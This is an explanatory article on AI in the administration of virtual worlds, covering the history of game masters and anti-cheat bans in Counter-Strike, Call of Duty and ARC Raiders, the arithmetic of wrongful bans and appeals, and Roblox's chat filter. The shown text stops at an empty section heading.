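# AI systems as administrators and game masters of simulated worlds

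## What an administrator of a virtual world does, and which parts AI has taken over

A virtual world is a simulated place that many people share and that goes on existing when they log off. Online role-playing games and social worlds are familiar examples. Bartle (2003), in *Designing Virtual Worlds*, adds that such a world has automated rules, which he calls its physics, that let players change things in the world but not the rules themselves. His definition excludes shooters, because nothing persists after the match, and tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, because they aren't automated. Both now belong to the subject, because a shooter player's account, with its rank and purchases, can persist between matches and be lost to a ban, and a language model can automate a tabletop game.

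Every virtual world has an administrator, meaning the people or software that make and enforce the rules and can change the world itself. A resident is a person who spends substantial time in the world and is subject to its administrator. For most of the history of virtual worlds, administrators were people assisted by hand-written code. Models that learn from data now do part of the work.

On a hypothetical evening, a resident of a virtual world types an impatient message to her team, and a filter rewords it before the others read it and tells everyone in the chat about the change. She then plays a match, and software flags it as suspicious based on telemetry, the stream of data the game records about her aim, movement and button presses. Before bedtime she gets a notice that the operator has banned her for cheating. Possibly no employee has looked at any of this. Roblox, a platform of mostly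 user-made games, announced a rewording filter like this one in March 2026. ARY News' *Roblox launches AI chat filter to rephrase offensive language* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry TF up!", which the chat now shows as "Hurry up!".

### Five tasks

The reworded message and the ban are both rulings, a ruling being one decision by an administrator about one resident or one event. Several kinds of work lie behind a ruling, and they are easy to lump together because one company usually does them all:

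- Writing rules, which means deciding what residents may do. Operators differ here: *Play of State*, an essay on sovereignty in online games, contrasts developers who treat the sale of a character on eBay as a breach of contract with developers who allow it.
- Detecting breaches among everything that residents say and do.
- Judging whether a particular act, in its context, broke the rule.
- Imposing sanctions, from a masked word to the deletion of an account.
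- Running the world's physics and events: what follows when a resident swings a sword or tries a door, and what else happens around her.

The chat filter in the example detected, judged and sanctioned in a single step, since the check that found the swear word also decided the outcome. The ban may have involved a person, because an operator can choose to have someone review a flag before a ban is issued. The ban notice may well read the same either way.

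Building a rule into a virtual world's physics can also make detection, judging and sanctions unnecessary. Bartle (2006), in *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments*, uses theft as an example. A developer can write ownership into the code, so that a player can pick up only what is unclaimed or already hers. Such a rule is, as Bartle puts it, "enforced by definition". If the developer instead forbids theft in the licence agreement, somebody has to notice thefts, decide cases and punish thieves. A resident who thinks a coded rule is wrong, however, has no ruling to appeal against and has to persuade the developer to change the code.

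### Wizards, volunteers and game masters

Roy Trubshaw began MUD ("Multi-User Dungeon"), the first virtual world to prosper, at Essex University in 1978, and Bartle wrote most of the finished game. Hand-written code ran its physics, and people ran the rest by decree. Bartle called his own role "arch wiz", according to Nautilus' *How We Make Gods*. Below him were the wizards, players who had earned the role by advancing past the top ordinary level. In 1988, Bartle wrote that wizards shaped the game to their will and coaxed lesser players into behaving in certain ways. Their only limit was a set of guidelines titled "Good Wiz Guide".

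*A Rape in Cyberspace* (Village Voice, 1993) describes how the administrators of LambdaMOO, a text world that ran on a Xerox research computer in Palo Alto, tried to stop acting as judges. These administrators, called wizards, programmed the world, settled quarrels between residents, and alone could issue the "toad" command, which erased a character and its account. After years of this, the wizards were tired and the residents resented them. Pavel Curtis, the chief wizard, announced a "New Direction" in which wizards would become technicians and carry out only what the community decided, but he did not say how the community would make decisions.

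Four months later, a resident under the name Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a small program that attributed actions to other people's characters, to write several of them into scenes of sexual violence in a crowded public room. The physics allowed it, and no written rule forbade it. One victim asked for a toading, and as many as 50 residents backed her. About 30 people met and talked for hours but reached no decision. A wizard who had sat through the meeting then erased Mr. Bungle on his own authority. Curtis responded by building petitions and ballots into the database, with results that bound the wizards. Eight months later, the residents had voted on a dozen measures and had an arbitration system with judges whom both sides accepted. Mr. Bungle had apparently come back under a new name by getting a new internet account.

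Bartle later counted the LambdaMOO experiment as a failure. He wrote that the residents could not agree on a form of government and, more seriously, that their power was illusory, because the developers still chose whether to implement what the residents voted for. He seems right about who held the power, but he slightly understates the importance of the ballots, since a wizard who ignored a binding vote would have had to do so in public.

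Commercial worlds had far more residents and needed far more people to run them. A mailing-list post by Peter (2000), *End of volunteers?*, reports that volunteers helped settle disputes in EverQuest, Asheron's Call and Ultima Online, the three big online role-playing games of the time, in exchange for free accounts and small perks. EverQuest's support staff consisted of volunteer guides and game masters. Shacknews' *Better Together Stories of EverQuest* describes how Bill Coyle, in character as a wizard, would tell a player with a bad connection to cast "the spell of Reset" on the modem. AOL's chat-room volunteers sued over the minimum wage, and Peter wrote that Ultima Online's developer was dropping its own volunteers in response. Ultima Online's volunteers also sued. Peter called the AOL plaintiffs disgruntled. Salon's *Volunteer revolt* (2000) was more even-handed about the Ultima Online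 case, granting that the company may have turned its fans into unpaid customer service staff but asking whether anyone had forced a volunteer to work 40 hours a week.

The alternative was paid staff, who were expensive. Engadget's *AGDC09* (2009) lists the teams behind World of Warcraft, then the dominant game in the genre: 37 people in game design and 2,056 game masters, or about 55 game masters for every designer. Game masters in online games also rescued stuck characters and restored lost items, so judging was only part of their work, but the figures still give a sense of what it cost to have a person answer.

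Human game masters have since disappeared from most online games. Mein-MMO's *As a child I wanted to be a gamemaster in MMORPGs* attributes this mainly to anti-cheat systems, which now detect cheaters and bots automatically, and adds that the quality of unpaid game masters varied a lot. This explanation deserves some caution because it is a trade-press account that relies on a supplier of services to game companies for its main claim. Wages probably mattered a good deal too.

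### Three kinds of model

A classifier is a model that gives an input a score or a label, such as "cheating" or "harassment". Its makers typically collect many examples that people have already labelled, adjust the model until its scores match those labels, and then use it to score unlabelled cases. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Classifiers have taken over much of the detecting in chat and in shooters such as Call of Duty and ARC Raiders. Where a score above the threshold triggers a sanction directly, they have taken over the judging too. The score doesn't include the explanation a human judge would write for a decision.

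Classifiers also partly determine what the rules are. People still write rules such as "no harassment", but in practice these are enforced against whatever the classifier scores above a threshold. An operator can move that threshold or retrain the model without changing the published code of conduct.

A language model produces text in response to other text, after training on a great deal of it. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as "large" if it has at least a few hundred million parameters, the numbers that training sets. Such a model can read a rule and a chat log and write a ruling with reasons, although the reasons are also generated text and may not be what produced the ruling. It can also act as a game master in the original, tabletop sense, running a role-playing game by describing the world, deciding what actions lead to and interpreting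 the rules. AI Dungeon was an early example, using a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs whole tabletop games, including plot, exploration and combat, without a human game master. They tested it with experienced players.

Two cases in the survey by Gallotta and colleagues show what changes when a language model runs the physics. CALYPSO, a set of tools for human game masters, used GPT-3 to fill in details about monsters, and the model sometimes gave wings to a creature that has none in the rulebook. A human game master could catch that error, but without one, the wings become part of the world state, the record of what is true in the world at a given moment. In the game Infinite Craft, players combine elements such as water and fire, and a language model decides what each combination makes.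 Judging from play, Gallotta and colleagues think the game asks the model only once per combination and stores the answer in a database. If so, every later player gets the same result because of the database, not the model.

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a world will look like or contain next, based on its past and the players' actions. In an ordinary game, the code stores the state of the world and draws the picture from it, so a door stays shut because a stored value marks it as locked. A world model such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 predicts the picture itself, frame by frame, and the door stays shut if the network predicts a shut door. Because no programmer wrote a rule about doors, developers can't explain a door's odd behavior by finding the line of code responsible.

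### Measuring a detector

Operators often advertise how much their detectors catch, but for someone who has been banned, what matters is how often bans are mistaken. Distinguishing these measures requires a few terms.

- The base rate is how common violations are among all the cases a system examines.
- Recall is the share of real violations that the system catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags.
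- Precision is the share of its accusations that are correct.

Of all the cases examined, the fraction that are real violations and draw a flag is the base rate times recall. The fraction that are innocent and draw a flag anyway is one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. Precision divides the correct flags by all the flags:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

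When violations are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones, because there are so many innocent cases. Raising the threshold usually removes some wrong flags but also lets more real violations through.

Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that the platform can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats. This figure is an upper limit on recall. It doesn't measure how many harmless messages the filter blocks, and, as the title indicates, it does not carry over to other languages. Recall is also hard for an outsider to check, because the system doesn't flag the violations it misses, so someone has to label a sample of all messages by hand.

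### What residents can ask of an administrator

*Declaring the Rights of Players* (Koster, 2000) is the best-known early attempt to say what administrators owe residents. Koster, a designer of online worlds, rewrote the French declaration of rights of 1789 and the American Bill of Rights for avatars, the figures through which people act in a virtual world. In his version, residents have the right to know the standards by which the administrator uses power, and nobody may punish them except under a code of conduct that was public before the offence. They may demand from every administrator "an account of his administration", and a world that does not separate its powers "has no constitution at all".

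Koster called the exercise hypothetical and printed the objections that other administrators sent him. One replied that he had no responsibility towards players and might have made them sign an agreement saying so. Another asked why the creator of an entertainment should owe anything to people who had chosen to become attached to it. The usual form of this argument is that residents can always leave. Koster had already answered in his preamble that leaving is easy but that this does not make people any less involved in a community. His answer looks stronger for someone who has years of friendships and purchases in one account than for someone who joined last week.

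As a working definition, an administrator is accountable when its residents can do four things:

1. learn the rule;
2. learn the reason for a ruling;
3. contest the ruling before someone able to reverse it;
4. change or remove the administrator.

Koster's nineteen articles cover published rules well. They partly cover removal, since special powers "can and should be removed" from anyone who no longer uses them for the common good. None of the articles sets up an appeal. An appeal needs an override, which is the power of someone other than the administrator to suspend, reverse or replace the administrator's rulings or rules.

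Changing or removing the administrator is the hardest of the four to secure. Bartle held that players cannot do it from inside the world, because they cannot depose whoever controls the physics as people can depose a government. In his words, "a deity with a parliament is still a deity". The closest exception he could imagine was a co-operative in which players elect the developers under real-world contract law, which nobody had tried on any major scale as of 2006. When the administrator is a model, residents might get a classifier switched off or a language model replaced, but the company that owns the servers would still choose the next one.

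## Automated bans for cheating: Counter-Strike, Call of Duty and ARC Raiders

The big online shooters base cheating bans on evidence from software on the player's computer, which scans for known cheats, and from models on the company's servers, which flag play that an honest person is unlikely to produce. The usual cheats are aimbots, which aim for the player, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. Valve (Counter-Strike), Activision (Call of Duty) and Embark (ARC Raiders, a shooter in which players keep their loot only if they get off the map alive) have each publicly described parts of their systems. Valve and Activision have also admitted to banning innocent players.

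### Signatures and the kernel

Signature matching is the older technique. An engineer obtains a cheat, finds a pattern in its files or memory that doesn't appear in ordinary programs, and adds the pattern to a list. The anti-cheat software then searches each player's machine for the listed patterns. Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) has long worked partly this way.

Cheat makers respond by changing the program until the pattern no longer matches, and the engineer starts again. In a 2018 talk, Valve programmer John McDonald called this "the treadmill of work", according to *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, a summary by Edgegap, which sells services to game developers. Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, the version Valve ran at the time, was especially vulnerable because 75–80% of its code came unchanged from Half-Life 2. Someone with a Half-Life 2 cheat from 2005 could get it working in Global Offensive in five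 to ten minutes.

A signature match is at least a specific accusation that a particular program was running on a particular machine. If the company told the player which program it was, she could answer that it was the software for her mouse. Embark warns players in its *Ban and enforcement policy* that outside software that interacts with the game may trigger a violation even when they didn't intend one.

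Cheats and detectors have both moved into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything else on the computer. An ordinary program can't reliably see what a program in the kernel is doing, so a detector outside it misses a lot. In *Ensuring Fair Play* (May 2026), Embark calls kernel-level detection a necessity because most commercial cheats operate there. At the time, ARC Raiders used Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat. By October 1, the studio was naming Denuvo as the source of its kernel-level protection, according to GamesRadar+'s *Embark promises to get stricter with Arc Raiders bans*, and was testing another product, Elytra, in its other shooter, The Finals. So in under half a year, a player had to trust at least two outside companies with kernel access to her computer.

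Kernel access hasn't ended the contest between anti-cheat developers and cheat makers either. Activision announced its own kernel-level system, Ricochet, in 2021. Within a week, a group of players who hunt cheaters said the driver had leaked to cheat makers, according to PC Gamer's *For COD’s sake*.

### VACnet and the player jurors

A cheat that matches no signature still changes how its user plays, and the server records that play. Valve took about a year to build VACnet, a neural network that analyzes these records. In the abstract of his talk, McDonald (2018) says one advantage of the method is that it needs nothing on the player's machine, where a cheat maker could tamper with it. He also claims that certain types of cheating fell by a factor of one hundred.

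VACnet depended on something Counter-Strike already had. Since 2012, trusted players had been watching recordings of suspects in a system called Overwatch and voting on whether they had cheated. Valve had set this up to decide cases, but years of votes also added up to a large collection of labelled examples for training a classifier. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* and Edgegap between them give the steps:

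1. For every shot, the system extracts how the player's aim moved from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after, plus the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit.
2. VACnet takes 140 shots from a stretch of eight rounds and estimates how likely a juror would be to convict the person who fired them.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the case goes to Overwatch, where jurors watch an anonymised recording of eight rounds.
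4. Software combines the jurors' votes using Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each vote as a separate piece of evidence. A conviction requires about 99.8% confidence.
5. The verdict joins the data on which Valve next retrains the model. Retraining took around six hours.

McDonald said he had picked the 140 shots and the time windows "sort of purely capriciously", and that the model only needed them to be the same every time. The 99.8% may be too high, because Naive Bayes assumes that jurors err independently of one another. If a particular style of play fools most jurors in the same way, adding more jurors raises the calculated confidence without making the verdict more likely to be right.

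Valve wanted a machine to pick the cases because people played about 600,000 five-against-five matches a day. Each match needed about four minutes of computation, for a total of about 2.4 million minutes a day, or roughly 1,700 processors running around the clock.

According to McDonald, jurors convicted in 15–30% of cases that came from player reports, compared with 80–95% of those submitted by VACnet. In a two-against-two mode where Valve had quietly switched VACnet on, the conviction rate for its cases reached 99% until cheaters adapted.

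These figures measure precision, not recall, and treat the jurors' verdicts as correct. They make the model look slightly better than it is, because Valve trained VACnet to predict jurors' decisions, and successful training would produce agreement with jurors even where they were consistently wrong. The obvious worry is that ordinary players would mistake exceptional skill for cheating. However, the jurors applied a strict standard of proof, so some of the suspects they acquitted were presumably cheating, which would make the measured precision too low.

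Even so, if Valve had banned every player VACnet referred, between 5% and 20% of the bans would have hit players whom jurors declined to convict. Edgegap reports that McDonald wasn't willing to ban on the model's confidence alone, because a VAC ban was permanent, shut the player out of 98% of the game's servers and left a lasting mark on their account with Steam, Valve's game store.

### From jurors to labellers

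Valve replaced Global Offensive with Counter-Strike 2 in September 2023. The new game's updated detection system, VAC Live, can act during a match. Dot Esports' *CS2’s VAC Live system is already banning cheaters faster than ever* quotes a June 2023 patch note from the game's test period, in which Valve announced that VAC would ban live and end the match when the round finished. Jurors who need to watch eight rounds can't vote before such a ban. Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* reports that by May 2026, players were seeing ban notices that named VACnet instead of VAC. The new label doesn't show whether a person ever confirms the model's finding.

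In August 2026, Valve brought back player review of suspected cheating. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that a limited number of invited players watch suspicious moments and give verdicts, which Valve uses as training data and which have no direct effect on the suspect. Championat's *Valve запустила бета-версию нового «Патруля» в CS 2 на базе VACNet* describes clips of 10 to 15 seconds, with opponents visible through walls so that the viewer can tell whether the player was tracking someone who should have been hidden. Participants may not record or publish what they watch. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) lists four questions they answer about each clip, on aim assistance, wallhacks, scripts that automate jumping, and signs that the player is a bot.

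This design is probably better for producing labels, because people get through short clips quickly and their answers identify the cheat involved. It is much worse for a suspect, because a juror in the old system could acquit her, while a labeller sees a few seconds of play and can only influence what some later model will count as cheating.

### What follows a detection

Operators often wait before they ban. VAC, for example, bans offenders in waves. Championat's *Valve заблокировала более 5 тыс. аккаунтов в CS 2* (2026), citing a tracking site, reports 4,707 banned accounts on February 25 and 31,350 over 30 days. Activision banned over 27,000 accounts in one weekend, when Modern Warfare III was free to try, according to Hitmarker's *Activision has banned another 27,000 Call of Duty accounts for cheating*. The delay makes it harder for a cheat's maker to work out how its users were detected,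 since they all lose their accounts at once. It also leaves an innocent player unable to connect the ban with anything she was doing or running at the time.

Cancelling a match when a cheat is detected is faster but gives up that concealment. Rocket League (2026), a car-football game, made Easy Anti-Cheat compulsory for online play on PC in April and promised that a detection mid-match would cancel the match without affecting anyone's ranking. A mistaken penalty against the account afterwards does more harm than a mistaken cancellation, which loses the players a few minutes.

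Some measures affect suspects without a formal ban. Valve's Trust Score model predicts how likely a player is to be banned in future, and matchmaking uses the prediction so that suspects tend to meet one another. McDonald said it doesn't reduce cheating but does reduce "the blast radius". A low-scoring player meets more cheaters but has no ruling to appeal, because nobody has accused her of anything. In Call of Duty, a suspect under a "shadow ban" may get worse matches or none at all while the security team investigates, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. According to PC Gamer, enough reports from other players can trigger a shadow ban against an innocent player.

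A hardware ban blocks the player's machine, not just the account, so opening a new account doesn't help. Embark reserves these bans for offences it considers severe, though GameBrief's *ARC Raiders Anti-Cheat Update and October 8 Details* (2026) reports that the studio has lowered the threshold. A streamer who had asked on air how he was still unbanned apparently received one in October, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders streamer gets hardware banned for aimbotting*.

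ARC Raiders went from lenient to severe in about nine months:

- In January 2026, Embark handed out 30-day suspensions for a first offence and returned loot to players whom cheaters had robbed. PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders is finally dishing out bans for cheaters* (2026) quotes players asking why the bans weren't permanent.
- A second offence cost 60 days and only a third meant a permanent ban, a ladder that Taylor-Hill of the site Insider Gaming thought too soft.
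- In February, Embark began banning permanently on "strong detections" and gave everyone else a suspension and a single second chance, as GamesRadar+'s *It's an ongoing fight and we're committed* reports.
- In October, it called its earlier approach "overly cautious" and made permanent bans standard for any account that it catches using cheats. GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Developer Warns of “No Second Chances* quotes the announcement.

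Under the October rules, Embark also permanently bans any account that has ever been associated with a banned copy of the game. This makes sense against cheaters who rotate through accounts, but one mistaken ban can now get a sibling's account banned too. Players who wanted tougher penalties mostly argued as though the detections were always right. The old ladder of penalties limited the harm from a wrong detection, because a first ban lasted a month.

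### How often a ban would be wrong

Suppose a game has 1,000,000 players, of whom 1% cheat. The operator's detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the operator bans everyone it flags. These numbers are assumed, and no company has confirmed similar ones. The second column assumes the same detector but a cheating rate of 0.1%.

| | 1% of players cheat | 0.1% of players cheat |
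|---|---|---|
| Cheaters | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Innocent players | 990,000 | 999,000 |
| Correct bans | 9,000 | 900 |
| Wrongful bans | 990 | 999 |
| Share of bans that are wrongful | 9.9% | 52.6% |

About one ban in ten is wrong in the first case, and more than half are wrong in the second. The operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01% in the second case to bring wrongful bans back down to one in ten.

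An anti-cheat team that reduces cheating can therefore make its own bans less reliable. GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reports that blatant cheaters, once present in one Counter-Strike 2 match in three, have almost vanished. If that's right and Valve hasn't changed its thresholds, innocent players should now make up a larger share of those it bans. Valve may well have changed them, but nobody outside the company can tell.

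The example also assumes that each player is checked only once, but real systems keep checking. If an innocent player has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged each month, and errors occur at random, about 1.2% of innocent players are flagged over a year, or nearly 12,000 out of 990,000.

Errors probably aren't random, though. If the detector mistakes an unusual controller or rare software for a cheat, it will flag the same person every month. This harms fewer people, but second chances don't help them much, since the same mistake will use up each one.

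A second check before the ban helps a great deal, even when it's imperfect. Suppose that 0.1% of players cheat and that people review all 1,899 flags, upholding 95% of those on cheaters and 1% of those on innocent players. That leaves 855 correct bans and about 10 wrongful ones, so the wrongful share of bans falls from over half to around one in 90. However, 45 of the flagged cheaters get away. The check only works if the reviewers make different mistakes from the model's. If they defer to its score, they prevent almost no wrongful bans.

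### Controllers, intent and appeals in ARC Raiders

Embark calls analyzing input telemetry one of its most effective tools, and has been working on models of this data with Anybrain, an outside anti-cheat company. Beebom's *Arc Raiders Devs Is Finally Addressing The Cheater Problem Plaguing the Game* contrasts this approach with looking for specific software signatures. The advantage is that a new cheat can still produce movements that don't look human, but disabled players often produce unusual movements too.

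Embark says accessibility devices are one of the harder problems in anti-cheat. Official ones are expensive, so players turn to lesser-known equipment, which cheaters can also use to gain an advantage. An adapter that converts mouth movements into button presses and one that steadies a cheater's aim may both register as an ordinary controller.

Embark's answer is that "the signal we care about is intent", which its systems estimate from telemetry and from patterns in how the devices communicate. This overstates what the data can show, because telemetry contains timings and movements, and a person or model has to infer intent from them. Embark also says it can recognise the official devices from major platforms accurately because they are common. This suggests it is less sure about cheap and home-made ones, so the players most at risk of a mistaken ban would be disabled people who couldn't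 afford the official product. That is an inference from Embark's description, and the studio reports good results so far.

Mein-MMO's *ARC Raiders geht einen wunden Punkt an, will fairer gegen Cheater vorgehen* reports that a paralysed man who plays ARC Raiders with his mouth was banned because the anti-cheat system treated the software for his special controller as a violation. If the report is accurate, the system reacted to software on his computer, not to how he moved in the game, so better telemetry models wouldn't have helped him unless Embark let them overrule the detector that flagged the software.

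Embark has made an unusually firm commitment on appeals. In May 2026 it said that a person on its team reviews every ban appeal; in February it was still "preparing to launch" a systematic manual review. In the May statement it also acknowledged that its agents have to use pre-written responses for consistency, and that players find this frustrating.

Players have complained of receiving identical, automated refusals and concluded that no one read their appeals. Their claims are unverified, they have an interest in the outcome, and some of them surely did cheat. But a player could receive the same letter whether an employee examined the case for an hour or nobody opened it, so the letter isn't evidence either way. Replies could be consistent and still name the type of detection, the date of the match and whether the reviewer watched a recording.

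A conscientious reviewer could also end up refusing nearly everyone. If half of the 990 wrongly banned players in the table's first column appeal, along with one in ten of the 9,000 cheaters, the reviewer sees 495 innocent people among 1,395 appeals, and all 1,395 players deny cheating. If cheaters appeal as often as innocent people do, only one appeal in ten is from an innocent person. A denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and an innocent player who hasn't been told what she supposedly did has little else to offer.

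Embark also uses appeals to test and refine its systems. If the outcomes are used as training data, wrongly refusing an appeal could reinforce the model's mistake.

### Bans that companies took back

In October 2024, Activision announced that it had disabled a "workaround" to one of Ricochet's detection systems. It said the workaround had affected a small number of legitimate accounts in Modern Warfare III and Warzone, all of which it had restored. Outsiders had apparently found a way to trigger the detector against people who weren't cheating. PC Gamer couldn't verify how it worked, but its article *Activision says it fixed a 'workaround' in Call of Duty anti-cheat* describes the case of BobbyPoff, a streamer who lost his account on October 3 and got it back about two weeks later, after fighting accusations online.

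The size of the problem is in dispute. According to Bitdefender, a security company, a hacker who took credit for it claimed that he had affected many thousands of players. He also said he could have carried on for years if he had targeted only random players and avoided famous ones. The first claim is a boast and may be false. The second seems right to me, though only because an unknown player appealing a wrongful ban looks the same as a cheater who denies cheating.

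Activision was also under pressure to catch more cheaters at the time. Two months later, in Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2024), its anti-cheat team apologized for catching too few, conceding that the system "did not hit the mark" at the start of a new season, particularly in Ranked Play. Studios face more pressure over missed cheaters than over wrongful bans, because everyone who loses to a cheater may complain, while the players who report wrongful bans are a small group whom others tend to disbelieve.

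Other operators have also admitted to banning innocent players. Valve reversed mistaken VAC bans in December 2025 and again in January 2026, describing the number as small. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that the January wave caught a designer of a map that Valve had just added to the game. In November 2026, an update to Respawn's shooter Apex Legends led to bans on about 1,000 innocent players. Kicevski's *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (2026) reports that within about two days Respawn had switched off the faulty detection and reversed the bans.

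Respawn's figure is the most specific of these, but it is only a count. Calculating a rate would require the number of bans over the same period or the number of innocent players the system checked. Neither Activision's admission nor Embark's statement on appeals includes a false-ban rate or the share of appeals that succeed.

A published reversal rate would help, but it wouldn't be the same as a false-ban rate, because some innocent players never appeal and the company that issued the ban also decides what counts as a mistake. A better estimate would come from having people who can't see the model's score review the evidence for a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones.

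All of these reversals began with a fault that affected many accounts at once. A lone player who is wrongly banned has a much harder time getting the ban reversed. One example is the Call of Duty player b00lin, though PC Gamer's report relies on his version of events and Activision had not commented. He had played 36.2 hours of the Modern Warfare 2 beta when Activision banned him permanently for "unauthorised software and manipulation of game data". He appealed and asked which software it meant. Activision replied that it couldn't say, because the answer might expose how its anti-cheat worked.

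He then filed a small claim in Britain for the price of the game. Activision didn't respond, so he won by default. The company paid but kept the ban because the court hadn't ordered it removed. He filed a second claim over the ban itself. Activision's lawyers produced no concrete evidence of cheating at the hearing, and b00lin came to believe the security team hadn't shared its evidence even with them. The judge ordered Activision to lift the ban and pay £711 in costs. By then, 763 days had passed, and he still didn't know what had set off the detector.

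The accusation came without evidence and failed once someone outside the company could demand some, though the ruling doesn't prove that Ricochet was wrong about him. Getting that ruling took a lot of persistence over a single game account.

### Should detection stay secret?

Studios have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret. According to Edgegap, if Valve had described one of its older detections at a conference, it would have stopped working before the livestream ended. Embark does not disclose several layers of its system, and its executive producer, Aleksander Grøndal, has acknowledged that the studio sometimes stays silent deliberately to avoid warning cheaters of what's coming.

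The law firm Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026) accepts that secrecy is often necessary. But it argues that the less players can see of how a studio reaches decisions, the more likely they are to regard enforcement as arbitrary, especially when a ban takes away income, tournament places or an inventory that took years to build. Fenwick is advising studios on how to avoid lawsuits, so it suggests procedural steps: checking whether human review is meaningful, documenting appeals, applying standards consistently, and making sure the terms of service match how the automated systems work. It also warns that players who sue may ask for internal discussions of false positives.

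The argument for secrecy is weaker for a model like VACnet than for a list of signatures. McDonald explained VACnet in detail on camera. He thought this was safe because a cheater who learned to behave during the fraction of a second the model examined would still look like a cheater to the jurors, whose verdicts would train the next version. That reasoning depended on a steady supply of new human verdicts, which may be part of why Valve has started collecting them again.

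Keeping a detector's workings secret is also different from withholding the evidence in one case. b00lin argued that whoever wrote the cheat would already know the offending program's name. He was partly right, but a cheat maker may not know that a detector recognises his program, or which version it recognises, and ban waves are meant to stop him from finding out. This reason for secrecy mostly disappears when a model judges play, because the evidence is a recording of the match. Valve used to show such recordings to jurors unconnected to the case, and it could have shown them to the accused.

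Where the evidence really is sensitive, an outsider could examine it in confidence. Before going to court, b00lin offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and take the dispute to an independent third party, but Activision refused. Laws that require platforms to give reasons, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, may make it harder for companies to refuse such offers.

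## Text chat filtered and rewritten by AI: Roblox

A chat filter has to check each message before anyone else reads it. In July 2025, Roblox reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day from about 98 million daily users. In the company's early years, people reviewed what users posted, including the founder himself. Roblox now estimates that checking chat by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators working around the clock. People still label training examples, investigate complicated cases and hear appeals, but software makes nearly all the decisions about individual messages.

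### From the keyboard to the chat window

Suppose a player sees a monster behind her friend and types a warning with a swear word in it. The example comes from Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the company's own announcement of its rewriting filter. Together with the 2025 account, it gives the steps:

1. The message goes to Roblox's servers before it appears on the friend's screen.
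2. Hand-written rules and a set of small models check it. The rules let Roblox block new terms within minutes of an event in the news. Each small model looks for one kind of violation, such as profanity or personal information, and engineers make it fast by training it to imitate a larger model.
3. If the small models are uncertain, a much larger model considers more of the context and decides.
4. The message passes unchanged, appears with "####" in place of the blocked text or, if the problem is profanity, appears in politer words.

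The larger model, which Roblox added in March 2026, in effect gives the filter two thresholds. The filter passes messages with low scores, acts on those with high scores, and sends the rest to the larger, slower model. Roblox says the largest models can't keep up with live chat and often produce more false positives, which is presumably why it reserves them for uncertain cases. It doesn't say how long an uncertain message waits.

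Before March, the friend would have seen a row of hash marks instead of the warning. Now he sees the warning without the swear word, and everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has been rephrased. Only the sender sees which wording broke the rule. Her original message still counts as a violation, and if she keeps swearing she faces the same penalties as before.

Before any messages are filtered, Roblox uses another model to estimate users' ages, which limits who can chat with whom. In a 2026 letter to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox says that since January every user has had to pass a facial age check before chatting. Someone placed in the 13–15 band can chat in games with users aged 9 to 17 and with trusted friends. In testing, the age model's average error for under-18s was 1.4 years, enough to put some children in the wrong band.

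Al Shouk reports that Roblox has disabled chat for users of all ages in the United Arab Emirates and other countries because it lacks adequate moderation for Arabic.

### What Roblox's figures measure

Roblox has published no figure for the effect of rewriting. The numbers in its announcement concern other features, and all of them are self-reported.

In experiments with warnings and time-outs in text chat, Roblox found 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer penalties arising from abuse reports. The effect is small, and it's hard to say what caused it. Some users may have learned to speak more politely, but if time-outs stop users from typing, there are also fewer messages to filter.

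Roblox says the upgraded filter misses personal information, such as phone numbers and social media handles, one-twentieth as often as the old one. In November, a Roblox manager claimed a 98% detection rate for English. If the upgraded filter still misses at least 2% of attempts, and the two figures cover the same kind of message, the old one missed at least 40%. Roblox hasn't published the old filter's miss rate, and the two measurements may not be comparable.

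The filter's record on harmless messages is harder to judge, because Roblox reports that it cut false positives in its personal-information filter by 30% but doesn't give the rate before or after. Roblox says it trains its systems to err on the side of removal. This is reasonable for phone numbers, because a missed one can put a child in contact with a stranger, while a wrongly masked number usually just means the user has to try again. But if the filter wrongly masked even 0.1% of 6.1 billion messages a day, a rate assumed here for illustration, about 6 million messages would be affected daily.

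Appeals offer only a little more evidence. Roblox's *California AB 587 Transparency Report* covers harassment, hate speech and extremism in the third quarter of 2023. Roblox acted on 13.6 million chat items in those categories. Users filed 397,553 appeals over chat and won 9,190 of them, or 2.3%. These appeals concerned moderation actions against users, so the figures don't include players who find a harmless word masked and, as is normal, just retype it.

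The same report attributes 8.1 million of the quarter's 15.2 million actions, across all types of content, to "moderator review". As defined in its glossary, this label can cover detection by machines as well as people, so the 8.1 million figure doesn't show how often a person made the decision.

### Two million messages recorded from outside

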